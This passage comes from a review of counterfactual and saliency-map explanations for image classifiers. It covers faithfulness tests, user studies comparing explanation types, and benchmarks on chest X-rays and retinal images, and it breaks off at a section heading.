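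The comparison probably favours SCE, because SCE follows one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. A pattern that fools many networks would also pass the test. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) accept this objection in a follow-up, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. They trained a classifier for blond hair on faces where hair colour almost always went with gender. SCE's flips carried over to the imitation 96.5% of the time, yet they describe many of these flips as masks and textures painted on the faces.

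They therefore put most weight on a score they call Gain. A teacher, usually another classifier trained on unbiased data, looks at each counterfactual. If only a spurious cue has changed, the teacher adds the image to the training data with its original label. After retraining,

Gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error before)

so an improvement from 80% to 90% is a Gain of 50%. On blond hair, SCE had a Gain of 23.4%, against 35.5% for the new method, DiDAE, which had a lower non-adversarial rate. Useless noise can't teach a classifier much, so Gain is harder to fool, but it measures the usefulness of a whole set of images. It can't show whether a particular counterfactual is faithful, and it depends on the teacher.

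### Starting from the classifier's own features

Many methods search the latent space of a separate generator, which may organise images differently from the classifier. Chowdhury and colleagues instead start from the activations of the classifier's next-to-last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary as a mirror. If z holds the activations for the photograph, d is their signed distance from the boundary and u is a unit vector at right angles to it, the method moves to

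z_k = z − 2k·d·u

At k = 0.5 the point lies on the boundary, and at k = 1 it is the mirror image of z. If the cat logit is 2 higher than the dog logit at z, the probability of "dog", considering only these two classes, is 12% at k = 0, 50% at k = 0.5 and 88% at k = 1. A generator turns each point into a picture, and its training penalises any difference between the classifier's output on that picture and the intended output. A user can raise k gradually and watch the picture change.

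Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to keep the picture close to the original by penalising pixel differences, but the generator learned to return almost the same picture with invisible noise that changed the class. They then penalised mismatched ratios of distances instead. If z_k is twice as far from the original as from some real photograph of a dog, the generated picture should also be roughly twice as far, in pixels, from the original as from that photograph.

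Chowdhury and colleagues blurred the counterfactuals and classified them again to detect any remaining noise. On handwritten digits, the share classified as the target class fell from 100% to 79% for the rival method C3LT, but only to 99% for Mirror-CFE. This test can miss noise, because on microscope images of blood cells even a plain adversarial attack kept 99% in the target class after blurring. Mirror-CFE's images from just past the boundary also kept 99%, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe their own blood-cell example as adversarial. The change became visible only further into the other class.

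The classifier's last features lack the fine detail needed to draw larger images, so the generator also receives activations from earlier layers. A class activation map limits where these activations may change. If the map misses a cue, the counterfactual image will probably keep it. The paper's most direct measure of faithfulness is the gap between the intended and the actual output. It is available only for Mirror-CFE, so it can't show that other methods are worse.

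### Patterns the generator cannot draw

StylEx's retina experiment showed that a generator trained without the classifier may never draw the lesions that the classifier uses. That failure was obvious because no decision flipped, but a partial failure is harder to notice. If a classifier uses both a lesion and image brightness, and the generator can vary only brightness, every counterfactual will change the brightness and the lesion will seem unimportant.

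DiDAE shows that a change to an image's representation can lose much of its predicted effect on the classifier when it is drawn as a picture. The method uses a foundation model, a large network trained for general purposes, to represent a photograph as a list of numbers. It moves this list along one direction from a dictionary of learned concepts, and a diffusion model draws the result. Bender and colleagues applied it to a classifier that tells fireboats from lifeboats. A linear approximation of the classifier predicted that the "water jet" direction would flip the classification of 444 images. Only 109 of the drawn images flipped the real classifier, and in 92 of those the water-jet value had also moved the right way. Another direction, automatically named "hertfordshire", went from 309 predicted flips to 4. Judged by predicted flips alone, it would have seemed the second most important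 direction.

Good generators deliberately remove unrealistic patterns, which creates a different problem. Some classifiers do respond to textures that people can't see, and an adversarial example then accurately shows what changes their output, even if people can't interpret it. Bender and colleagues regard such responses as local accidents that don't represent the classifier's wider behavior. This is reasonable when a doctor wants to know which visible finding mattered, but filtering out these patterns also removes evidence of whether small disturbances can fool the classifier. Sensible counterfactuals are therefore little evidence of robustness, which needs a separate adversarial test.

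The best way to help a generator capture the fine details a classifier uses is to train it with the classifier, as StylEx does. To test a suspected cue such as a watermark, researchers can add or remove it by hand, without using a generator.

### Properties that change together

When a counterfactual image changes both a person's smile and their gender, as in the work of Singla and colleagues, it doesn't show whether the classifier uses both features or the generator learned to change them together. A later section describes a user study with artificial animals (Two4Two) in which background changes misled participants.

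Hvilshøj and colleagues propose the Label Variation Score to detect such changes. They train a separate classifier for each label, such as lipstick or smiling, and measure how much its predictions change between the original and the counterfactual. When a method adds makeup, the lipstick prediction may change, but the smile prediction should not. The score works only for labelled properties, and it can't show whether the explained classifier uses them.

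Showing which property changed the classifier's decision requires changing one property at a time. DiDAE does this by moving along a single dictionary direction, whereas an earlier method that moved straight across the decision boundary changed hair colour, gender and makeup together. But if the classifier relies about equally on two properties, changing one may not be enough to flip the decision, because the other still supports the original class. A single direction can also change more than the property it is named for. For a classifier of railway cars, the direction named "tracks" often removed the car and turned the scene into a view down an empty line.

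### Changes that come from copying

Many methods first reproduce a photograph with the generator before editing it, and the classifier may score this copy differently from the original. Suppose the original scores 0.9 for "smiling", the unedited copy 0.7 and the counterfactual 0.4. The edit lowered the score by 0.3, but someone who sees only the original and the counterfactual will attribute the full drop of 0.5 to it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about models that answer questions about pictures, where flaws left by the editing model may change the answer.

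Bender and colleagues describe two ways to find the noise from which a diffusion model will recreate a photograph. The standard method, DDIM inversion, loses fine detail and smooths the picture. A newer method stores a separate noise image for every denoising step, so the model reproduces the photograph exactly when no edit is made. They use the newer method for nearly all their measurements.

When a generator cannot copy an image exactly, the fairest comparison is between the counterfactual and the unedited copy. *LeapFactual* (2025) does this for handwritten digits, using measurable properties of their shape. Papers should still report the classifier's scores on the original, the unedited copy and the counterfactual, so that readers can see the copying error.

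### Edits that another classifier chose

Zeng and colleagues note that errors in one-step estimates like FastDiME's can make the classifier's gradient unstable. DVCE adds a robust classifier to help with this. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) criticise this dependence on an additional network that has to work on noisy images.

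The real classifier still determines whether the decision flips, but the helper may determine which features change. Suppose that the real classifier's score is 3·tag + smile, with both values at 1, that the decision flips at 0, and that the helper responds only to smiles. The method then leaves the tag alone and lowers the smile from 1 to −3, an exaggerated frown. This flips the real classifier's decision, but the viewer never learns that removing the tag would have lowered the score from 4 to 1.

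SCE reduces this risk by training its helper to imitate the classifier it explains. Oueslati and colleagues remove the helper by building the classifier into the diffusion model, together with a layer of named concepts that users can switch on and off. This approach seems to suit new systems better than classifiers already in use. StylEx's AttFind search avoids the problem because it needs no gradient.

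### One answer among several

Even a faithful counterfactual shows only one way to change the decision, as in Wachter and colleagues' law-school example. Random restarts don't help much if they keep finding the same change. On Square, SCE's diversity was 95.5% with its blocking mechanism, compared with 7.4% with random variation alone.

For the blond-hair classifier, some of SCE's counterfactuals darkened the hair, and others changed features related to gender, which exposed a spurious cue. A single counterfactual with darker hair would have made the classifier look sound. But SCE usually finds only one or two distinct counterfactuals per photograph, and failing to find another is weak evidence that none exists. *LeapFactual* reports that some searches stop before they reach the other class because the gradient vanishes, much as it does for the two-pixel image (1, 1).

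### Known answers and random weights

Researchers have tested counterfactual methods, like saliency maps, on images where the feature that determines the label is known. In FakeMNIST, Hvilshøj and colleagues give handwritten digits random new labels and add a dot in the top left corner that indicates the label, so the digit is irrelevant. Their invertible method changed the classifier's prediction for every image and left the digits alone. The two gradient searches changed the prediction for 68% and 84% of the images and wrongly altered the digits. However, the invertible method explained its own network, while the gradient searches explained an ordinary convolutional one, so part of the difference may come from the networks.

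Bender and colleagues correlated background brightness with the label in the Square dataset, and the classifier learned to use the background instead of the square. They then compared how often the counterfactuals changed the background with how often they should have. The ratio was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME. The three older methods also flipped the classifier's prediction for only 3% to 32% of the images, and when they succeeded, they mostly pointed to the wrong feature.

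The fireboat experiment was also a known-answer test. Bender and colleagues had selected the training photographs so that water jets became a shortcut for the classifier, and DiDAE ranked the water jet first among thousands of directions. On artificial pictures that each contained several three-digit numbers, DiDAE ranked the number that determined the label and the planted spurious number in the top two places, and no other direction produced a confirmed flip. These are good results, but DiDAE's developers ran the tests themselves, and the first author decided which directions were spurious in the fireboat experiment.

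*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, warns that a test of this kind assumes the classifier has learned the intended rule. It recommends reporting the classifier's accuracy to support that assumption.

Nobody seems to have published a randomisation test for counterfactual generators like the one Adebayo and colleagues ran on saliency maps. The closest result is the 2023 finding that DVCE's robust helper can supply meaningful directions even for a classifier with random weights. A full test would gradually replace the classifier's weights with random values and generate new counterfactuals at each stage. If a method still produced a convincing smile for a random network, the smile would have come from the generator or the helper. Many diffusion methods might do badly on this test, because their generators are meant to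 make any edit look sensible.

### Old faults and new ones

Saliency maps share several of these faults. Guided Backpropagation outlines an object whatever the network has learned, and a generator can likewise draw a plausible smile whatever the classifier has learned. The choice of generator affects a counterfactual much as the choice of baseline affects an attribution. Both kinds of explanation can also score well on popular metrics without reflecting any classifier. A fixed mask over the middle of the image beat learned saliency maps on one metric, and a nearly unchanged image can have an excellent FID.

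The generator can change features the classifier ignores, a problem saliency maps don't have. Unlike a misleading heatmap, which leaves the photograph unchanged, a misleading counterfactual contains invented evidence, and the more realistic it looks, the less reason a viewer has to doubt it.

On the other hand, a suspicious counterfactual is easier to investigate than a suspicious heatmap. A researcher can run the classifier on the original, the unedited copy and the counterfactual, then restore the changed regions one at a time to see when the decision flips back. If restoring the mouth makes no difference, for example, the change to the mouth was not needed for the flip. Checking a heatmap this way requires first choosing what to put in place of the highlighted pixels.

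## How well people understand a classifier from each kind of explanation

People may learn nothing from a faithful explanation of a classifier because they misread it or overlook the important part, so researchers have to test explanations on people. Some ask participants to predict the classifier's answers on new images. Some ask which features it relies on, to see whether participants notice a bias. Others test whether people make better decisions with an explanation, for example by catching the classifier's mistakes. Many also ask how satisfied people are with the explanation or how much they trust the classifier. A good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others, since people can be satisfied with an explanation that misled them.

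### Trust in a classifier that looked for snow

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, measured how its explanations affected people's trust in a classifier. They deliberately trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs where only the wolves had snow behind them, so it learned to detect snow. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that participants said whether they trusted the classifier after seeing some of its predictions, and again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same predictions. Their trust fell, which was appropriate because the classifier relied on snow.

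People can evidently learn from a heatmap that a classifier relies on a cue as obvious as snow. But the same people answered twice, so part of the change in their answers may have come from seeing the photographs again. Trust is also an indirect measure of understanding. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on finding biases, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased.

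### Predicting the classifier's answers

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* tested this in 2020 on 64 people with a technical background, who had to say whether a VGG-16 network would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they saw 12 similar training photographs with the network's decisions on them. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation for the 12 training photographs, but never for the photograph they were judging.

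The group with heatmaps correctly predicted the network's answer 60.7% of the time and the group without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. Both groups scored below the 71% they would have reached by answering "yes" every time. The network reported a cat in ten of the photographs, four of them wrongly, and missed the cat in the other four. The participants could not know this, but their answers suggest that many were judging whether the photograph showed a cat instead of whether the network would detect one. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

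The heatmaps had a much larger effect on which features people thought the network used. Of the features mentioned by people who saw heatmaps, 83.9% were things a heatmap can highlight, compared with 54.6% in the group without heatmaps.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 online workers, about 720 of whom passed the checks on their answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images. Some saw only the images and answers, and others also saw one of six kinds of saliency map. A control group saw maps of the visually striking areas, made without using the classifier.

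Colin and colleagues hid all explanations while people predicted the classifier's output, because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, if a method coloured the whole image red for "wolf" and blue for "husky", people who saw these maps would predict the output perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works.

The study used three tasks. One repeated the experiment with huskies, wolves and a classifier that relies on the background. In another, the classifier distinguished two families of leaves that a layperson can't tell apart by shape. The third used ImageNet images of kit foxes and red foxes, two classes that an ordinary network often confuses. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds, for four of the six methods. An asterisk marks results significantly better than those of the group without explanations.

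| Shown with the study images | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with the husky classifier, which people can mostly understand by knowing where the evidence is. No map helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because the maps showed people which regions the classifier used but not which features it used there, a familiar weakness of saliency maps. To check this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less on tasks where the regions looked more alike. This supports their suspicion, but the evidence comes from only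 three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

They also found that deletion scores, the usual measure of faithfulness, did not predict which maps would help people. If anything, maps with better scores helped less. Deletion scores are unreliable, so this may be evidence against the scores more than against the usefulness of faithfulness.

### Noticing a cue that nobody has mentioned

An auditor usually doesn't know in advance which spurious cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore warned one group of participants about possible spurious cues but not another. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

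Some of the classifiers were sound and others relied on a planted cue. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this reliance by adding the cue to images without it, and called a classifier spurious if its answer switched to the associated class more than 85% of the time. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which estimates how much a class depends on a user-defined concept, and influence functions, which identify the training images that mattered most to a prediction. The table shows the median ratings.

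| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Spurious, not warned | Sound, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. With SmoothGrad, the median rating fell from 4 to 3, so the maps may have raised some doubt, but a 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the classifier. TCAV is of limited use against unknown cues because someone has to think of a cue before TCAV can test for it. The ratings may also understate what people noticed, since Sixt and colleagues found that people approve of models they know to be biased.

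The maps themselves are part of the problem. In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands, some with a hospital tag. All four attribution methods they tried tended to highlight the tag even when the network ignored it, so a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the classifier uses it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and claims in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It scores how well an explanation method separates models that rely on spurious correlations from models that don't. A person looking at the maps may still miss a difference that the score detects.

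### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Explanations could also help people decide when to rely on a classifier. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister et al., 2021) tested this in 19 studies with 50 online workers each. It compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a heatmap, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with typical parts from the training data. Most studies used photographs of birds, with the species names removed so people could not rely on what they already knew.

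In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so the heatmaps hardly helped them tell the two apart. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people believe predictions. But they had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so people may tend to believe a classifier even when they see no explanation.

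In another task, participants saw four candidate species for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, people were right 71.2% of the time on photographs the classifier had labelled correctly, but only 26.4% of the time on those it had mislabelled. When Kim and colleagues asked instead which species the classifier had chosen, people were right on 53.6% of the mislabelled photographs. So when the classifier was wrong, the heatmaps gave people some idea of which species it had chosen but little help in recognising the mistake.

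*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for, among other things, asking for finely graded ratings of vague concepts and hiding the similarity values that the prototype classifiers compute. These objections matter more for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree than for Grad-CAM.

The participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would choose a classifier without explanations over one with them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores.

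HIVE still differs from real decision-making, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because the participants were not bird experts and nothing depended on their answers. The next section covers a few studies that gave explanations to doctors.

### Counterfactuals against a plain grid of images

None of these experiments included counterfactual images. The StylEx study tested only whether people could recognise and name attributes. In OCTET's study of a driving classifier, counterfactuals helped people predict the classifier's answers, but only 20 people saw them.

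Sixt and colleagues set counterfactuals a harder test. They argue that an explanation method should help people understand a model better than a well-organised display of images and predictions does, because people often discover biases just by looking at what a model does. Twitter users, for example, noticed that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people.

To know the right answers, they built Two4Two, which generates artificial pictures. Each picture shows one of two abstract animals made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is moved inwards on "Peeky" and outwards on "Stretchy". The position of these legs runs from 0 to 1, and between 0.48 and 0.52 the two animals are equally likely. The generator can also vary the animal's colour, the shape of the blocks from cubes to spheres, the posture and the background.

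Sixt and colleagues then built two biases into the images. In the ambiguous range of leg positions, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information. Block shape also correlated with the type of animal, but only where leg position already identified it. The classifier was an invertible network with 96.7% accuracy. Altering only the leg position changed its decision 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. Changes to the first three attributes also moved the score in a consistent direction, while changes to the background moved it in random directions.

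Each participant saw one of three explanations of this classifier:

- The grid showed 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's logit from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy".
- The counterfactuals showed one animal per row, changing step by step as its score changed. Sixt and colleagues made these pictures by running the network backwards.
- The concepts came from a method that finds recurring patterns in the network's activations. Each pattern appeared as a row of example pictures with the matching regions highlighted.

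In a preliminary study of 50 people, only 49% of the 43 valid participants found the colour bias with the grid, which confirmed that there was room for improvement. For the main study, Sixt and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and expected counterfactuals to beat the grid. They recruited 240 people with academic degrees, who watched tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers excluded 48 whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstandings, which left 192. Participants marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

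| Attribute | Correct answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not significant (p = 0.441). Counterfactuals were significantly better for leg position and colour and significantly worse for the background, though Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons in advance.

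The colour result is this experiment's best evidence for counterfactuals. The grid had blue and red animals in every column, and many people concluded that colour could not matter because they expected every picture to fit the rule. A counterfactual keeps the same animal and changes its colour as the score changes, which makes a weak tendency easier to see.

Counterfactuals can lead people to treat small changes as relevant. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure the attributes in the images. Along a row of counterfactuals, leg position changed by 0.66 on average and the background by only 0.045. Yet 21 people mentioned a change in the background, and 12 of them decided that it was relevant. The counterfactuals came from the classifier itself, so no separate generator could have added errors. The background did sometimes change the classifier's decision, but not in a consistent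 direction.

People did worse than guessing when given concept-based explanations. Some expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time, and others could not tell whether the highlighting on an animal referred to its colour, shape or posture. Saliency maps would probably cause the same confusion, and Sixt and colleagues designed Two4Two partly to challenge such methods. But they did not test saliency maps, so the experiment can't show that counterfactuals are better.

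According to Adebayo and colleagues, a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that attribution maps helped people no more than showing them the most similar training images did.

### Counterfactuals against saliency maps

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, compared the two families directly. Their classifier, which had an accuracy of 91.7%, decided whether a chest X-ray showed pneumonia. They made the counterfactuals with a CycleGAN, a pair of GANs that learns to turn one kind of picture into another and back again, here healthy lungs into lungs with pneumonia. An ordinary CycleGAN knows nothing about the classifier, so they added a penalty for images that the classifier doesn't assign to the target class:

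penalty = (p_healthy − target for healthy)² + (p_pneumonia − target for pneumonia)²

If the target is pneumonia, the target values are 0 and 1, so an image with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has a penalty of 0.18. With the penalty, 94.7% of the counterfactuals changed the classifier's decision, compared with 37.8% for an ordinary CycleGAN.

In the user study, 118 people saw counterfactuals, LIME's superpixels or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Only eight of them had experience in health care. Everyone predicted the classifier's diagnosis for the same 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified, and learned its decision after each prediction. A slider blended each X-ray with its explanation. Afterwards, participants described what they thought the classifier based its decisions on, and answered questions about satisfaction, trust, emotions and self-efficacy (here, confidence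 that they could detect pneumonia with such explanations in future).

The table gives the advantage of counterfactuals as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Against relevance propagation | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's diagnosis | 1.47 | 1.55 |
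| Describing what it pays attention to | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |
| Self-efficacy | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Feeling less angry | 0.83 | not significant |
| Feeling more relaxed | 0.96 | not significant |

An effect of 1.5 is very large. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers better than about 93% of those with heatmaps. But this is also the measure that the study's design is most likely to have inflated. People could see the explanation while they made their predictions, and each counterfactual changes the X-ray towards the diagnosis that the classifier did not give. If the slider makes the lungs cloudier, the classifier must have called the original healthy. Anyone who worked this out could predict nearly every answer without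 knowing what the classifier relies on. A heatmap gives a much weaker clue, if any. Colin and colleagues hid their explanations during the test for this reason.

The descriptions are better evidence, because people wrote them after the predictions. Participants earned points for saying that the classifier looked for cloudiness in the lungs, and the counterfactual group said this more often. However, Mertes and colleagues assumed that cloudiness was the right answer because the training data defined pneumonia that way. They did not test this by changing one attribute and seeing how the classifier responded, as Sixt and colleagues did. If the classifier had partly relied on a hospital tag, someone who wrote "cloudiness" would still have received full marks. And a CycleGAN trained on images of healthy and cloudy lungs will tend to add cloudiness whatever the classifier uses.

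Mertes and colleagues also had no group without an explanation, so the study can't show how much either kind of explanation helped compared with seeing only the classifier's decisions. They suggest that counterfactuals did well partly because pneumonia appears as a change of texture, and that further work should test other uses. If the classifier had relied on a source tag or a snowy background instead, heatmaps might well have matched counterfactuals.

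Mertes and colleagues found that people who saw LIME's explanations trusted the classifier about as much as people who saw counterfactuals, although they were much worse at predicting its decisions. The researchers note that this trust may not have been justified. Their result is a good argument against using trust to measure understanding.

### What a fair comparison would need

The experiments can't be combined into a ranking, because they left out different groups.

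| Experiment | Classifier's answers alone | Saliency maps | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* | yes | yes | no |
| Colin and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Kim and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Adebayo and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| OCTET's user study | yes | no | yes |
| Sixt and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
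| Mertes and colleagues | no | yes | yes |

None of these experiments included all three groups. Only Mertes and colleagues tested both saliency maps and counterfactuals on the same task. When Sixt and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, they named the Mertes study as the one that had evaluated counterfactuals by asking people to predict a model's output.

A fair test would give all three groups the same classifier and the same number of images, and show the group without explanations a grid like that of Sixt and colleagues. The researchers would need to establish which cues the classifier uses by changing them one at a time. They should also include several kinds of cue, because a tag in the corner favours heatmaps and a change of colour favours counterfactuals, so testing only one of these would largely determine the result. Some participants should get a sound classifier, to check whether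 the explanations make people suspect every classifier.

Studies should test participants on new images without explanations, and without having told them which cue to expect. Participants should predict the classifier's answers and say what it relies on. Studies can also ask about trust and satisfaction, but should report those answers separately.

The counterfactuals should come from a generator such as StylEx or a diffusion model, used with an ordinary classifier. Unlike the invertible network of Sixt and colleagues, such a generator can introduce errors, and the experiment should also measure the mistakes people make with its images.

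It would also need more people. If the true difference between counterfactuals and the grid is as small as the one Sixt and colleagues observed, a study would need roughly 470 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Their groups had 62 and 71. The cost of such studies is moderate. Sixt and colleagues estimated £1,400 for comparing one explanation with the grid, and Colin and colleagues about $50 for testing one saliency method on one task. Preparing the materials takes much more effort, and Sixt and colleagues ran over ten pilot studies before they settled on their design.

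## Finding shortcuts and unknown signals in medical images

Medical images are useful for testing explanations because doctors often know which parts of an image a classifier should use. For example, a radiologist can outline a collapsed lung on an X-ray, and researchers can check whether a heatmap covers roughly the same area. Some classifiers also predict things that doctors can't see in the images, such as a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. In these cases, an explanation might reveal something new about the body or a fault in the data.

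### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating ten common findings on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

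Comparisons of this kind often use two scores. The hit rate works like the pointing game, with the radiologist's outline as the target. The other score measures how well the two areas overlap, after a threshold has turned the map into a region:

IoU (intersection over union) = area in both the region and the outline / area in either

The mIoU is the mean intersection over union (IoU) across many images. Grad-CAM's trouble with small findings probably comes partly from its coarse grid. If each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a radiologist outlines a 16 by 16 pixel nodule inside one cell, a map that highlights exactly that cell has an IoU of 256/1,024, or 0.25. A map of an enlarged heart that fills nine whole cells could score close to 1.

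Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) had reached a similar result in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, which tested eight methods on X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Networks trained to locate these findings did better than every heatmap. Some heatmaps also hardly changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights, which is a more direct sign that they don't explain the classifier.

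### What a localisation score can show

An outline marks the disease, but the classifier may have used something else. Four cases are possible for a classifier that gets the answer right:

| The classifier uses | The map highlights | Localisation score | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the finding | the finding | high | yes |
| the finding | something else | low | no |
| a hospital tag | the tag | low | yes |
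| a hospital tag | the finding | high | no |

The score depends only on where the map's highlights fall, so it can't separate the first case from the last, or the second from the third.

Even when the classifier uses the right evidence, a perfectly faithful map could score below a radiologist, because the classifier may need only one edge of a collapsed lung to recognise it. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that doctors shouldn't use these heatmaps to find the boundaries of a disease, but weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful.

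Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the classifier was more confident. The classifier may be less confident when it relies on evidence outside the finding, in which case a badly placed map would be a useful warning. But large, obvious findings could also raise both confidence and the map's overlap with the finding.

Building the explanation into the classifier can remove some of this ambiguity. *MedicalPatchNet* does this with a network that works on patches of the X-ray. It uses the outlines in the CheXlocalize dataset to compare the network's own maps with those that Grad-CAM and two related methods produce for a standard network. If a map shows exactly what each patch contributed to the score, poor overlap with the outlines reflects the classifier's behavior rather than an error in the map.

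### StylEx on eyes and chests

Google researchers, including some who had developed StylEx, applied it to medicine in a study released as a preprint in June 2023 and later published in a journal. The study, by Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, had four stages:

1. Train a classifier and check on other images that it has learned something.
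2. Train a StylEx generator with that classifier, so that the generated images keep what the classifier responds to.
3. Search for the style coordinates that change the classifier's score most, and generate images with each one raised and lowered.
4. Show these images to a panel of doctors, machine learning engineers and social scientists, who suggest what each attribute is and why it might help the classifier.

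The study covered eight predictions from photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina (fundus photographs) and chest X-rays. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

| Image | Prediction | AUC | Attributes that passed the search | Attributes the panel discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
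| Front of the eye | cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | low haemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | high HbA1c (poor blood sugar control) | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Retina | sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | high blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Retina | smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | abnormal | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

Lang and colleagues wanted classifiers with an AUC of about 0.8 or more, because explaining a classifier that has learned almost nothing is of little use. The classifiers for HbA1c and smoking have AUCs well below that.

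The search differed from the original AttFind. According to the supplement to the preprint, the generator had 5,952 style coordinates, and the researchers discarded the first 2,048 because these tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They moved each remaining coordinate up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's output changed by more than 0.15. With a typical cut-off of 10%, a coordinate had to change the output by that much in more than 10% of the images of both classes, or in more than 20% for one class. The researchers adjusted the cut-off by hand for each classifier to leave about ten coordinates. Like AttFind, the search dropped coordinates whose effect had no consistent direction.

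If a coordinate follows a normal distribution, moving an average image four standard deviations along it puts the image beyond all but about one in 30,000 real images. Edits this large are easy to see, but the classifier may respond to them more strongly than to the differences between real patients.

The panel discussed only 15 of the 42 attributes that passed the search. One expert for each kind of image chose them, partly by whether the change was clear and looked physiologically plausible. This saved time, but it could have removed shortcuts, which may look implausible to a doctor. Because of this selection, the proportion of sensible findings among the 15 is also weak evidence about the classifiers.

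### Cataract spokes, eyeliner and pale eyelids

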